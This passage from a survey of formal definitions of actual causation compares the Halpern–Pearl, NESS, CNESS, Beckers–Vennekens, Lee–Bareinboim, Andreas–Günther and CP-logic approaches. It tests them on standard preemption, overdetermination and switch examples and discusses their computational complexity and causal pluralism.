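The earlier versions are harder in general because checking a witness also involves test (b), which covers many combinations of variables. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler, Halpern and Ivrii (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, proved this for the 2005 version using a new family of complexity classes they defined. Part of the 2005 version's extra difficulty comes from AC3. Under the 2001 version, every cause is a single event, so there are no smaller sets to check. Halpern and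 Pearl believed that this was also true of the 2005 version, but Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, showed that it was not.

*Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) considers a more limited kind of model, the fault tree, which engineers use to show how failures of parts combine to make a system fail.

| Version | Models in general | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Σ₂ᴾ-complete; NP-complete if every variable has only two values | NP-complete |
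| 2005 | D₂ᴾ-complete | NP-complete |
| 2015 | DP-complete; NP-complete for a single event | Polynomial time |

Σ₂ᴾ and D₂ᴾ are one level above NP and DP in the standard hierarchy. Only problems that take polynomial time stay manageable as models grow. The 2015 version's lower complexity also carries over to some concepts defined using causation. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) defines harm partly in terms of actual causation, and deciding whether an act harmed someone is also DP-complete.

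The 2015 version is much simpler for a fault tree that combines failures using only "and" and "or", where it amounts to the but-for test applied to minimal groups. Repairing one part of such a tree never makes another part fail, so holding other failures fixed can never help to save the system. We can repair all the candidate parts, see whether the system works, and then put back each fault in turn to check that every repair was necessary.

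## Definitions that combine production and dependence

Both the NESS test and the Halpern–Pearl definitions count Filipa's flip of the switch as a cause, although leaving the switch alone would also have lit the room, through the other bulb. Several definitions take this into account by counting an act as a cause only if it helped to produce the outcome and its absence would not have done something comparable, though they differ on what is comparable. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* lists several of these definitions as refinements of the Halpern–Pearl approach, although its own method uses the 2015 version of Halpern–Pearl.

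### When the absence would have produced the same outcome

Beckers and Vennekens, in *A Principled Approach to Defining Actual Causation*, build their 2018 definition on four principles:

1. If an outcome depends on an act, the act is a cause.
2. A cause must contribute to the outcome through a chain of NESS steps.
3. A contribution that comes too late does not count.
4. If an act is a cause of an outcome, its absence would not have been a cause of the same outcome.

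The second and third principles together make production necessary for causation, allowing omissions in the chain and taking account of timing.

Beckers and Vennekens also prove that an outcome depends on an act exactly when the act produces the outcome and the act's absence would have produced the opposite outcome. Their definition of causation keeps the first condition but weakens the second. An act is a cause if it produces the outcome and its absence would not have produced the same outcome, even if its absence would not have produced the opposite outcome either.

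This is enough to make each of the two fires a cause. The northern fire produced the loss of the house. Without it the house would still have burned down, but the lack of a fire at the north wall would not have helped to burn it. In Y = X1 ∨ X2, X2 = 1 is sufficient for Y = 1 by itself, and X1 = 0 adds nothing to it.

Filipa's flip fails the second half of the definition because the switch would light the room in either position, through the right bulb or the left. Unlike the Halpern–Pearl versions, the definition also handles the story where the assassin poisons the coffee only because the bodyguard has already added an antidote. It excludes the antidote as a cause of the victim's survival because, without it, the assassin would not have poisoned the coffee, and the antidote's absence would also have produced survival.

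For the rock-throwing example, Beckers and Vennekens use the model with a variable for each rock's arrival. Suzy's throw is a cause because it produced the shattering, and not throwing would not have contributed to it. Under the equations alone, Billy's throw would also be a cause, as with the two fires, but it is not one because his rock arrived too late.

Beckers and Vennekens also use timing to handle the simpler antidote story, in which nobody poisons the coffee. If the assassin gave up the plan before the bodyguard acted, the coffee was already safe and the antidote came too late to be a cause. If the antidote went in first, it is the cause, even if the victim never drank the coffee. They admit that this sounds wrong and blame our vague sense of when an omission takes place. Their answer avoids a question about defaults but raises one about when something failed to happen, which is not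 much easier to answer.

The definition has more trouble with early preemption. In the example of the broken window, if the man had not been aggrieved, the other person would have thrown a rock. The absence of his grievance would therefore have helped to produce the breakage, so under the definition his grievance is not a cause. Beckers and Vennekens reply that the other person might have missed. To represent this, they add a variable for her accuracy. Because she never threw, the actual events do not determine its value, so they consider both possibilities. The absence of an event now disqualifies that event as a cause only if the absence would have produced the outcome in every such possibility. If she misses, the window does not break, so the man's grievance counts as a cause.

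By the same reasoning, Filipa's flip is a cause if the left bulb might have failed. Beckers and Vennekens accept this and support it with a case from McDermott. A fielder catches a cricket ball that was heading for a brick wall with a window behind it. Most people deny that the catch kept the window safe, presumably because they don't expect the wall to let a ball through.

However, reliability does not seem to matter in other cases. In Hitchcock's story, a supervisor will shoot the victim if the trainee assassin does not. If the supervisor never missed, the trainee's shot would not be a cause of the death under this definition, even though the trainee's bullet killed the victim.

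### Comparing the routes to the outcome

Beckers later proposed a different solution, the counterfactual NESS definition, or CNESS. It compares the routes by which an act and its absence lead to the outcome. C = c is a cause of E = e if:

1. C = c NESS-causes E = e along some path.
2. For some other value c′, C = c′ would not have NESS-caused E = e along that path or along any path made up only of variables on it.

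The trainee's shot leads directly to the death, but without it the death would have come about through the supervisor. The supervisor is not on the direct path from the trainee's shot to the death, so the trainee's shot is a cause however accurate the supervisor is.

CNESS also gives the usual verdict on the rock-throwing example in the standard model, without any timing. The actual path is ST → SH → BS. If Suzy had not thrown, the path would have been ST → SH → BH → BS, which includes Billy's hit, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause because it fails even the NESS test.

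The second condition covers shorter paths because of the case in which only Billy throws. In that case, the plain NESS test counts Suzy's not throwing as a cause of the shattering, along the path ST → SH → BH → BS. If she had thrown, the path would have been ST → SH → BS, whose variables are all on the longer path. So her not throwing is not a cause under CNESS. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) adopts CNESS over the NESS and Halpern–Pearl definitions.

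The drawback is that switches become causes again, as Lee and Bareinboim point out. Flipping the switch produces light through the right bulb, and not flipping it would have produced light through the left one, so the two paths differ. The result also depends on which parts of the lamp have variables, and it can differ between the two switch positions even though nothing about the lamp justifies the difference. If we leave out the right bulb and write C2 = ¬S and Y = S ∨ C2, moving the switch to the right is a cause of the brightness, because the alternative path goes through C2. But when the switch is on the left, its position is not a cause, because the alternative path goes straight from S to Y and both of those variables are on the actual path.

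Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, compares whole networks of variables instead of single paths. The paper combines six meanings of "sufficient" with two of "necessary" to get twelve definitions of causation. One is equivalent to the 2015 Halpern–Pearl definition, which can therefore naturally be read as a form of the NESS idea. Beckers prefers another. Under that definition, the cause and some other actual facts are sufficient for the outcome along a network, but an alternative to the cause, combined with the same facts, is not sufficient along that network or any part of it.

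Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, reaches almost the same verdicts by a different method. In a nondeterministic model, an equation can allow several values instead of fixing one. This makes it possible to simplify a model by cutting an arrow between two variables. If we cut the arrow from BH to BS, for example, the bottle shatters whenever Suzy's rock hits, and when it doesn't, the bottle may or may not shatter. A cut has to meet two requirements:

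- The actual values of the remaining variables in the equation must still guarantee the actual result.
- No other route may remain between the two variables we have disconnected.

An act is a cause if, in the original model or some simplification of it, the outcome might have been different without the act.

If we cut the arrow from BH to BS, the bottle might have survived without Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw would matter only if we cut the arrow from Suzy's hit to the shattering. But Billy's rock missed, so what remained would not guarantee that the bottle shattered, and his throw is not a cause. For the two fires, we can cut either fire's arrow because the other fire guarantees the loss, so both are causes. The requirement that what remains guarantees the effect plays the part of production, and the requirement that the effect might not have happened without the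 cause is dependence.

Beckers defends this definition by arguing that the purpose of claims about actual causation is to test whether we have the right causal model. We often know a model only as the simplest one that fits our data, and looser models remain possible. Beckers suggests that this vindicates the old idea that causation is dependence, provided that we consider a very wide range of ways things might have happened. The range must be wide enough for the flip to count as a cause. The right bulb guarantees that the room is bright, so we can cut the left bulb's arrow, and the room might then have been dark without the flip.

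The 2025 definition improves on the 2021 one in at least one case. Suppose again that only Billy throws, and add a variable for whether Suzy's aim would have been accurate. The 2021 definition then counts Suzy's not throwing as a cause of the shattering, but the 2025 definition does not.

### Productive actual causation

Lee and Bareinboim's definition restricts which surrounding facts we may change. To test whether X = x caused Y = y, we choose another value x′ for X and, if necessary, new values for some other variables. But we can use only variables that would have kept their actual values if X alone had changed to x′. X = x is a cause if some choice meets three conditions:

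- C1 (dependence): With all these changes, Y no longer equals y. Changing only some of the same variables would not have been enough, whatever values we gave the others.
- C2 (production): There is a path from X to Y on which every variable in between changes its value and is itself a cause of Y = y. We may not set any of these variables directly.
- C3 (asymmetry): In the model where X is x′, X = x′ does not itself meet C1 and C2 for the same outcome.

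To test whether the northern fire is a cause, we can remove the southern fire as well, since it does not depend on the northern one. With both fires removed, the house survives, but removing only one would not have saved it, so C1 holds. C2 holds automatically because nothing lies between the northern fire and the house. C3 holds because adding the northern fire to a situation without it can never save the house. The northern fire is therefore a cause, and so is the southern one.

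To test Suzy's throw, we remove Billy's throw as well. The bottle then survives, which it would not have done if we had removed only one throw. Suzy's hit lies on the path from her throw to the shattering, changes from 1 to 0, and is itself a cause by the same test. C3 holds because her throwing always shatters the bottle in this model. Billy's throw fails C2 because its only path to the shattering goes through his hit, which is already 0 and stays 0 when we remove his throw.

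The flip fails C1. Both bulbs respond to the switch, so we may not set either one, and changing the switch alone leaves the room bright. The Halpern–Pearl definitions count the flip as a cause because they let us hold the left bulb off.

C1 also avoids some counterexamples to the earlier Halpern–Pearl versions. The man who loaded an unused gun is not a cause of the prisoner's death, because removing the fatal shot alone saves the prisoner. In the election won by 17 votes to 2, a vote for the loser is not a cause of the victory. That vote matters if eight of the winner's votes move to a third candidate, but moving those eight to the loser would change the result without changing that vote.

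C2 needs interpretation. As Lee and Bareinboim word it, a variable between X and the outcome must be a cause under the same changes used to test X. This wording gives the wrong result for the single spark that started both fires. The house would have survived without the spark, so C1 requires no other changes. But removing only the northern fire does not save the house, so the northern fire would fail C2, and so would the southern fire. The spark would then not be a cause, although it passes the but-for test. Lee and Bareinboim discuss a case with the same structure, in which a captain orders two riflemen to shoot, and there they test each rifleman under a separate set of changes. Their algorithm does the same. On this reading, the spark is a cause.

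Lee and Bareinboim include a table comparing their definition with earlier ones, in which only theirs gives the usual verdicts on overdetermination, preemption and switches. They list the 2018 definition as wrongly rejecting preempting causes, although Beckers and Vennekens concluded that it counts Suzy's throw as a cause. The results differ because Lee and Bareinboim test the 2017 version, which has no timing, on the standard equations, including BH = BT ∧ ¬SH. In that model, Suzy's not throwing would have helped Billy's rock to hit, so her throw fails the asymmetry condition. Beckers had already criticized the 2017 version for this when introducing CNESS.

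Adding times to the standard equations would not change the result, because Suzy's failure to throw would still come early enough to help Billy's rock. The 2018 definition also needs the equations that Beckers and Vennekens prefer, in which Billy's rock does not depend on Suzy's. With those equations and timing, it gives the usual verdicts on the fires, the rocks and the flip. Lee and Bareinboim can still claim to be the first to get these verdicts with an ordinary structural causal model, because timing is an addition to such models. Their entry would also be right for early preemption with a backup that cannot fail.

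### Preemption or switch?

When the model takes the other person's grievance as given, the broken window and the lamp have the same equations. A definition that uses only equations and actual values then cannot count the man's grievance as a cause without also counting Filipa's flip. Lee and Bareinboim conclude that telling preemption from a switch requires deciding how to model the case, which no definition can settle.

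Lee and Bareinboim make the point with a model of preemption that has no intermediate variables, Y = X ∨ (B ∧ ¬X), where X is the preempting act and B the backup. If B is fixed at 1, this becomes Y = X ∨ ¬X, which makes the outcome certain. The lamp model reduces to the same equation if we leave out the bulbs. They recommend adding intermediate variables to show how the outcome came about, as SH and BH do for the rocks.

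This argument works only if the backup is fixed. If B is a variable, X ∨ (B ∧ ¬X) is equivalent to X ∨ B, the equation for the two fires, and both X and B are causes. Intermediate variables are also not enough by themselves. They exclude Billy's throw as a cause, but Suzy's throw is a cause only if Billy's throw is a variable too. If we keep SH and BH but take Billy's throw as given, we have nothing left that we may change along with Suzy's throw, so her throw is no longer a cause.

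The same is true of early preemption. Lee and Bareinboim do not count the preempting act as a cause, but only because their model omits the backup's readiness to act. If the other person's grievance is a variable, we may remove both grievances, and the man's grievance becomes a cause of the breakage. But the boulder then also becomes a cause of the hiker's survival, because the two cases have the same equations and values. Hall's argument that equations are not enough to determine causation therefore still applies to the definition.

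The verdict on the lamp also depends on which variables the model includes. If the model has a variable for whether someone screws in the left bulb, the definition lets us remove that bulb, and the flip becomes a cause. If we add a similar variable for the right bulb, the flip is no longer a cause. C3 now fails because leaving the switch on the left would meet C1 and C2 in the same way. It is sensible to model both bulbs alike, but the definition does not require it.

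Lee and Bareinboim offer another way to separate the two cases, based on the legal doctrine of *novus actus interveniens*, under which a free act by another person breaks a causal chain. A modeller can mark the second person's decision as a free choice, cut the arrows leading into it and hold it at its actual value. She then stays at home whatever the man does, so the breakage depends on his grievance. The lamp case involves no free choice, so the flip remains excluded. The drawback is that the verdict on the man would change if the backup were an automatic rock-throwing machine.

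### Leaving the facts open

In *Difference-Making Causation* (2021), Andreas and Günther use models that specify how events depend on each other but not everything that happened. On their definition, one event causes another if some such model leaves open whether either event occurred and the first then makes a difference to the second. In *What Does It Take To Make A Difference?*, Beckers objects that this definition lets an event cause something that is not causally downstream of it.

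Their latest definition, from 2025, is one of seven that they have proposed. Günther (2024), in *Factual Difference-Making*, presents the approach as an alternative to counterfactual theories that does not face the problem of redundant causation. The test goes roughly as follows:

1. Set aside enough facts that the rest do not settle whether C or E occurred, but no more than necessary. Equations for variables that are not downstream of C can go too.
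2. Hold the remaining facts fixed, add C, and check that E follows.
3. Check that each fact set aside was deviant, unless it lies upstream or downstream of C.

For the northern fire, we set aside both fires and the loss of the house. Adding the northern fire back guarantees the loss, so that fire is a cause. For Suzy, we keep the fact that Billy's rock did not hit and set aside his throw. Adding her throw guarantees the shattering, so her throw is also a cause. The broken window example works the same way if we set aside the other person's grievance.

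In the lamp example, by contrast, the flip is not a cause, because we can never leave both the flip and the brightness open. If we keep the fact that the left bulb is off, the equations imply that the switch is to the right. If we set that fact aside, they imply that the room is bright either way.

Beckers (2026), in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, proves that this definition is equivalent to a counterfactual one. The original requires that the remaining facts leave E open, while the counterfactual version requires that E not follow when we suppose that C did not occur. Both also require that E follow when we add C. If E followed both when we add C and when we suppose that C did not occur, it would follow from the remaining facts alone, so the two requirements are equivalent. Beckers also shows that the definition is equivalent to one that Andreas and Günther had presented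 as a regularity theory, which defines causation using sufficient conditions under laws. Ackermans (2025) had already proved a similar result in *Factual Difference-Making is Equivalent to a Counterfactual Theory*.

Andreas and Günther could reply that two definitions can agree on every case and still explain causation differently. Beckers grants this but notes that their argument against counterfactual theories relied on verdicts, which are identical here. The proof shows that the definition's successes are no reason to prefer factual to counterfactual thinking, though it doesn't show that the definition is wrong.

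The requirement about deviant facts raises a more serious difficulty. It keeps the flip from counting as a cause when the model has a variable for whether the left bulb is in place, provided that its being in place is normal. But Beckers describes a trainee surgeon who saves a patient while a supervisor stands ready to operate if the trainee loses her nerve. The supervisor's readiness is normal, even required, so we may not set it aside, and the trainee's operation does not count as a cause of the patient's survival. If the trainee and supervisor are assassins, the trainee's act does count as a cause of the victim's death, because planning a murder is deviant. Andreas and Günther's earlier definitions separated preemption from switches by structure alone. Beckers argues that they must now either give up the structural distinction or accept wrong verdicts on more detailed switches.

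### Verdicts on the standard cases

These verdicts assume that both fires, both throws and both grievances are variables, and that the lamp's power supply and working bulbs are taken as given. None of the definitions counts Billy's throw as a cause.

| Definition | Each fire | Suzy's throw (late preemption) | The man's grievance (early preemption) | Filipa's flip (switch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 version, no timing, standard equations | Cause | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
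| Beckers and Vennekens, 2018, own equations and timing | Cause | Cause | Not a cause, unless the backup might have failed | Not a cause, unless the left bulb might have failed |
| CNESS | Cause | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Beckers, 2025 | Cause | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Lee and Bareinboim, 2026 | Cause | Cause | Cause | Not a cause |
| Andreas and Günther, 2025 | Cause | Cause, if Billy's throw is deviant | Cause, if the other person's grievance is deviant | Not a cause |

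## Four answers to one story

Under most definitions of actual causation, an event either is a cause or is not. *Towards a General Framework for Actual Causation Using CP-logic* (Beckers and Vennekens, 2014) puts four definitions into a common form that gives a number, and applies all four to one story. An assassin poisons a victim's meal, and a murderer poisons the dessert. The victim dies just before dessert. If the assassin had not acted, a backup would probably have poisoned the meal instead.

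The story combines two kinds of preemption. The assassin's act stopped the backup from starting, which is early preemption. Only the death itself stopped the poisoned dessert from killing the victim, just as only the bottle's shattering stopped Billy's rock from breaking it, so that part is late preemption. Depending on the definition, the assassin's score as a cause of the death is 1, 0 or something in between.

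### Writing the story as laws

CP-logic, short for causal probabilistic logic, is a language for laws that may or may not take effect. The conditions of a law stand to the right of an arrow, and its possible result stands to the left with a probability. The dinner needs six laws:

(Assassin : p) ←
(Murderer : q) ←
(Backup : r) ← ¬Assassin
Dies ← Assassin
Dies ← Backup
Dies ← Murderer

The first law means that the assassin poisons the meal with probability p, for reasons outside the model. The third means that if the assassin does not act, the backup acts with probability r, and otherwise nothing happens. The last three have no probabilities because each poison is certain to kill.

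A structural causal model would need a single equation for the death, Dies = Assassin ∨ Backup ∨ Murderer. CP-logic has a separate law for each way of dying, so a definition can drop one law and keep the others. CP-logic also has built-in defaults, since every variable starts out false and a law can only make it true. Vennekens (2011), in *Actual Causation in CP-logic*, compares this to the view of a detective who wants to know why a murder victim is dead and has no interest in why the victim was ever alive. The model therefore lists causes of death and treats being alive as the default.

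A set of laws generates a probability tree, which starts from a state in which nothing has happened and forks whenever a law with more than one possible result operates. Each path through the tree is a complete story, including the order of events. In the path for the dinner, both poisoners act, the victim dies when the law Dies ← Assassin operates, and Dies ← Murderer then operates with no further effect. A law that requires an event not to happen can operate only once that event is no longer possible, so the backup acts only after it is settled that the assassin won't.

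The order in which the rocks arrive doesn't affect the prediction. If Suzy's rock shatters the bottle with probability 0.9 and Billy's with probability 0.8, the bottle shatters with probability 0.98 either way. But we need the order to tell whose rock shattered the bottle, and a path through the tree shows it.

### The template

To test whether C caused E, Beckers and Vennekens change the laws and then remove C:

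1. Drop the irrelevant laws, meaning those that played no part in bringing about E.
2. Fix the intrinsic laws, so that they always have the result they actually had.
3. Leave the remaining laws open, with their original probabilities.
4. Prevent C, and compute the probability that E does not happen.

If T is the original set of laws, the changed set is

T* = (T \ (Irr ∪ Int)) ∪ Intᵇ

where Irr contains the irrelevant laws, Int the intrinsic ones, and Intᵇ the intrinsic ones with their actual results. The score is the probability of ¬E in T* under the intervention do(¬C). C is a cause if the score is above 0, and a higher score is meant to indicate a more important cause.

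Each definition fills in the two blanks differently:

| Definition | Irrelevant laws | Intrinsic laws |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | None | All that operated |
| Hall07 | None | Those that operated and could not have gone differently without losing C or E or adding a new event |
| BV12 | Those that did not operate before E but still could have | All that operated |
| Production | Those that did not operate before E, or whose result was already in place | All that operated |

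Dependence is the but-for test with probabilities added, and Production is a version of Hall's second concept. Hall07 extends Hall's 2007 definition to laws with probabilities. BV12 comes from Beckers and Vennekens's *Counterfactual dependency and actual causation in CP-logic and structural models* (2012).

BV12 rests on the idea that any difference between the actual world and the imagined one should be due to the absence of C. If a law could have operated even with C present but didn't, its operating in the imagined world would be an unexplained difference, so BV12 drops it. BV12 keeps a law that C's presence had ruled out, because removing C may be what sets it off.

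Vennekens's earlier version treats late events the same way, explaining that "one simply cannot cause what is already the case". It is stricter than BV12 in that C counts as a cause only if E could not have happened without it, so the assassin would not count as a cause if there were even a small chance that the backup would act. BV12 requires only some chance that E would not have happened without C.

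### The assassin's scores

Dependence fixes everything that happened, including the poisoning of the dessert. Without the assassin, the laws are:

Murderer ←
(Backup : r) ← ¬Assassin
Dies ← Backup
Dies ← Murderer

The dessert now kills the victim whatever the backup does, so the probability of survival is 0.

Hall07 keeps the same laws but treats the murderer's decision as uncertain again. If the assassin had poisoned the meal and the murderer had done nothing, the victim would still have died and nothing new would have happened. The murderer's law is therefore not intrinsic, and its probability returns to q. Without the assassin, the victim survives only if neither the backup nor the murderer acts, which has probability (1 − r)(1 − q).

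Under BV12, the law Dies ← Murderer is irrelevant because it could have operated before the death but did not. The laws about the backup remain relevant because the assassin's act had made it impossible for them to operate. The victim survives if the backup does nothing, which has probability 1 − r.

Production also drops the laws about the backup, because they never operated. The assassin's poison is then the only thing that can kill the victim, so without the assassin the victim is certain to survive, and the score is 1.

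If r = 0.8 and q = 0.5, Hall07 gives 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Beckers describes the four definitions by what they allow to happen in the imagined dinner:

| Definition | What can happen without the assassin | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Only events that happened before the death, with the same results | 1 | 1 |
| BV12 | Those events, and any that they had prevented | 1 − r | 0.2 |
| Hall07 | Any event, as long as the events necessary for the death do not go differently | (1 − r)(1 − q) | 0.1 |
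| Dependence | Any event, as long as the events that actually happened do not go differently | 0 | 0 |

The 2014 paper describes the first two definitions in terms of events that "led to" the death. Beckers's later wording is more accurate, because both definitions keep the poisoning of the dessert, which happened before the death but did not lead to it. The 2014 paper also describes Hall07's result as the probability that the victim will die, but the calculation gives the probability of survival.

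Without the backup, the laws have the same form as those for the two fires. CP-logic applies only one law at a time, so Beckers represents a tie as two paths, one for each order, and counts an act as a cause if it is a cause on either path. Each fire then scores 1 under Production and BV12, 0 under Dependence, and 1 − q under Hall07, where q is the probability of the other fire.

### What the numbers leave out

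A score of 0.2 means that the victim would have had a 20% chance of surviving an imagined dinner, and the definitions disagree about who else could have acted at that dinner. It does not mean that the assassin probably didn't cause the death, since the story leaves no doubt about which poison killed the victim. The scores are also not shares of a total, since each of the two fires can score 1.

The scores also depend on facts that have little to do with the assassin. If the backup had been unreliable, with r = 0.1, the assassin's BV12 score would have been 0.9 instead of 0.2 for the same act. Someone has to estimate r even though the backup never did anything. Hall07 also needs the probability that the murderer would act, although we know the murderer did. If the murderer had been certain to poison the dessert, the assassin would score 0 under Hall07 and not be a cause.

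Blame is missing too, as Beckers shows with a harmless story that has the same laws. Billy's six o'clock alarm wakes him and Suzy in time for school. Suzy had set hers for five past six, which would also have been early enough, and if Billy had forgotten to set his, their mother would probably have set one. Billy's alarm gets the same scores as the assassin's poison. Beckers expects most people to hold the assassin fully responsible for the death, which favours Production. But Beckers finds it reasonable to say that Billy was not a full cause of the children arriving on time.

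To separate such cases, *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015) adds norms to the template. A law can have a second probability, which represents how it ought to behave. The final version, in Beckers's thesis, uses these probabilities for open laws where they exist, and multiplies the score by the probability that C would not have happened if everyone had followed the norms.

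Suppose the norm for all three poisoners is 0. The backup and the murderer then do not poison anything wherever their laws are open, and the assassin's score rises to 1 under both BV12 and Hall07. Under Dependence it stays at 0, because the poisoning of the dessert is still fixed as it happened. No norm forbids setting an alarm, so we use Billy's ordinary habits instead. If he sets his alarm nine days out of ten and r is still 0.8, his BV12 score falls to 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The two stories now get different scores, but only because we have added information about how people should behave.

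### Did the uneaten dessert cause the death?

The murderer should score 0 because nobody ate the dessert. Three of the definitions, Dependence, BV12 and Production, give this result. They all fix the assassin's act and keep the law by which it kills, so the victim dies with or without the murderer.

Hall07 counts the murderer as a cause. In the version of the story where neither the assassin nor the backup acts, the dessert kills the victim. The only events in this version are the murderer's act and the death, which both actually happened, so it is a reduction, a version of the story with nothing new in it. Without the murderer, the victim would have survived in this reduction, which makes the murderer a cause. The definition takes no account of the order of events, and none of the six laws includes the fact that the victim died before dessert.

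The template gives the murderer a score of (1 − p)(1 − r) because it treats the assassin's decision as still open. With p = 0.5 and r = 0.8, this is 0.1, the same as the assassin's score when q = 0.5. If the assassin were less likely to act, with p = 0.1, the murderer would score 0.18 and count as the more important cause.

Beckers proves that a positive score always matches a positive verdict under Hall's definition only for "simple" stories, in which every law that isn't necessary can go either way. The dinner is simple when we test the assassin but not when we test the murderer, because once the assassin is absent the backup has to be absent too. The verdict on the murderer still holds, since we found a suitable reduction directly. But it disappears if the backup was certain to step in, because every version without the assassin then contains a new event. Whether the uneaten dessert caused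 the death should not depend on how reliable the backup was, since the backup did nothing.

We can correct the verdict by adding a variable, Dessert, for whether the victim eats the poisoned dessert. Two laws replace Dies ← Murderer:

Dessert ← Murderer ∧ ¬Assassin ∧ ¬Backup
Dies ← Dessert

If the assassin does not act, the victim can now die only through a new event, either the backup's poisoning or the eating of the dessert. Hall07 therefore fixes the assassin's act, and the murderer scores 0. The assassin's score remains 0.1.

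But the same variable changes the assassin's score under BV12 from 0.2 to 0. In the original model, the dessert could have killed the victim before the meal did, so BV12 drops it. In the new model, the assassin's act prevents the victim from eating the dessert, so BV12 keeps it. Without the assassin, the victim dies from either the backup's poison or the dessert.

| Definition | Assassin, original laws | Assassin, with Dessert | Murderer, original laws | Murderer, with Dessert |
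|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| BV12 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hall07 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Dependence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(p = 0.5, q = 0.5, r = 0.8)

The new variable turns late preemption into early preemption, and under BV12 the preempting act is not a cause when the backup cannot fail. Beckers reports that early preemption is the only one of Hall's examples where the result under BV12 differs from Hall's judgment.

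Vennekens would object to the new variable. He criticizes Halpern and Pearl for encoding which rock arrived first in the variables for the two rocks' hits. In his view, the order belongs to the particular story, and the laws should describe only how things work in general. CP-logic can reverse the order without changing any laws. If the victim had eaten the dessert first and died of it, BV12 would give the murderer 1 and the assassin 0 under the original six laws. The objection is reasonable for the rocks, since either could have arrived first. It is less convincing for a dinner, where dessert normally comes last and a victim who has already died cannot eat it. A definition should handle a model that includes these facts.

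BV12 has a more basic problem, which Beckers demonstrates with an admittedly artificial case. Either A or C is enough to bring about B, and E happens if B and C both happen or if neither does. In the actual story, C brings about B, E follows, and the law by which A brings about B operates only after that. E depends on C, because without C, A would still have brought about B, and B without C prevents E. But BV12 drops A's law because it operated too late. Without C, B then doesn't happen either, so E happens anyway and C scores 0. The first principle of Beckers and Vennekens's 2018 definition rules out this result.

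### Changing the permitted witnesses

The template shows exactly where the four definitions differ, but a definition that fits it may still not make sense. The 2014 paper lists two further definitions, which combine Hall07's rule for intrinsic laws with the rules for irrelevant laws from BV12 and Production. They give the assassin scores of 1 − r and 1, as BV12 and Production do, but both also give the murderer a positive score. Each drops the law by which the dessert kills but leaves the assassin's decision open, so the victim may survive simply because the assassin might not act. The score measures only how likely E is to fail without C, not whether C would have made any difference. Beckers's thesis leaves out these two combinations.

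Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, also leave part of their definition blank, but they fill it with facts instead of laws. Their definition has three conditions:

1. C and E both happened.
2. Some permitted statement is true, and if C had not happened and this statement had still been true, E would not have happened.
3. No weaker claim than C would do as well.

The permitted statement is the witness. If the permitted statements are lists of facts such as "Billy's rock did not hit", the definition agrees with the 2015 Halpern–Pearl definition in any structural causal model. It gives yes-or-no verdicts, not scores.

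In the model with the Dessert variable, permitting different facts as witnesses reproduces several of the answers about the assassin. If we permit no facts, the definition reduces to the but-for test, and the assassin is not a cause. If we permit both "the backup did not act" and "the victim did not eat the poisoned dessert", the assassin is a cause, as under Production. If we permit only the fact about the dessert, the verdict depends on whether the backup was ready to act, so the assassin is a cause with probability 1 − r, or 0.2. This matches BV12's original score, but here the number is the probability that a yes-or-no claim is true. Hall07's score has no counterpart here because it requires imagining that the murderer did not act, which is not a fact.

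The choice of witnesses matters even more once they can contain "or". The statement "Suzy's rock did not hit or Billy's did not" is true because Billy's rock did not hit. In a causal model, Halpern and Pass let us satisfy such a statement in any consistent way, including by supposing that neither rock hit. If Billy had not thrown and neither rock had hit, the bottle would have survived, so this witness makes Billy's throw a cause of the shattering.

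With no restrictions on which facts can be held fixed, everything becomes a cause. Suppose a cyclist rode past the burning house. Then "the cyclist rode past or the house survived" is true. If we hold that statement fixed, the house would have survived had the cyclist not ridden past, so the cyclist counts as a cause of its loss.

Banning "or" altogether has its own drawback when we evaluate counterfactuals by the most similar possible world, as Lewis did. Halpern and Pass imagine Bob in a room with a bomb that he could defuse by entering a secret 100-digit code. He runs away and the bomb explodes. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, running away is a cause of the explosion, because Bob could have stayed and entered the right code. Without "or", running away is a cause only if he would in fact have entered the right code had he stayed. This seems better for a long code that he does not know,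 but the Halpern–Pearl verdict seems better if the code has one digit and he could have found it by trying every number. Halpern and Pass are exploring whether to permit only alternatives that are normal in some suitable sense, so that choosing witnesses would involve judgments about normality.

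## Whether the definitions compete or answer different questions

Production, BV12, Hall07 and Dependence each give the assassin at the dinner a different score. Beckers and Vennekens prefer to think of the definitions "as answering different questions, all of which have their use", rather than conclude that three of them must be wrong. In a parenthesis, they give three examples of uses: determining responsibility, understanding the assassin's state of mind, and minimizing the chance of murders. They do not say which definition suits which use.

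At least one of the uses, assessing the assassin's state of mind, depends on what the assassin believed about the other poisoners, which none of the four scores includes. An assassin who had never heard of them would have expected the victim to live if the meal was left alone, whatever the true probabilities were.

Causal pluralism is the view that there is more than one concept of causation. If it is right, people who disagree about the assassin may be answering different questions. To test this, we need to say what those questions are.

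### Matching definitions to questions

Four questions about the dinner seem to fit the four definitions. As before, the backup would have acted with probability r = 0.8, and the murderer with probability q = 0.5.

| Question | Definition | Assassin's score |
|---|---|---|
| What brought the death about? | Production | 1 |
| Would removing this act alone have prevented the death? | Dependence | 0 |
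| What did the act add, given the backups it displaced? | BV12 | 0.2 |
| What would the act have added if the other events had been left to chance? | Hall07 | 0.1 |

A coroner wants to know what brought about the death, and Production gives the correct answer, the poison in the meal. Under Dependence, the coroner would have to report that neither poison killed the victim, because removing either one leaves the other. BV12 would lead to a similar mistake if the backup had been certain to act, because the assassin would then score 0.

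Someone reviewing the household's security wants to know which single change would have saved the victim. Dependence correctly implies that stopping the assassin would not have been enough. A reviewer who relied on Production would recommend guarding the meal, but the victim would then have eaten the dessert. Production can also miss a change that would have worked. When Suzy bombs her target, Billy's shot at the enemy pilot is not a cause under Production, although preventing it would have saved the target.

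The reviewer needs the score as well as the verdict. Without the murderer, the assassin would have scored 0.2 and counted as a cause, but stopping the assassin would probably still not have saved the victim.

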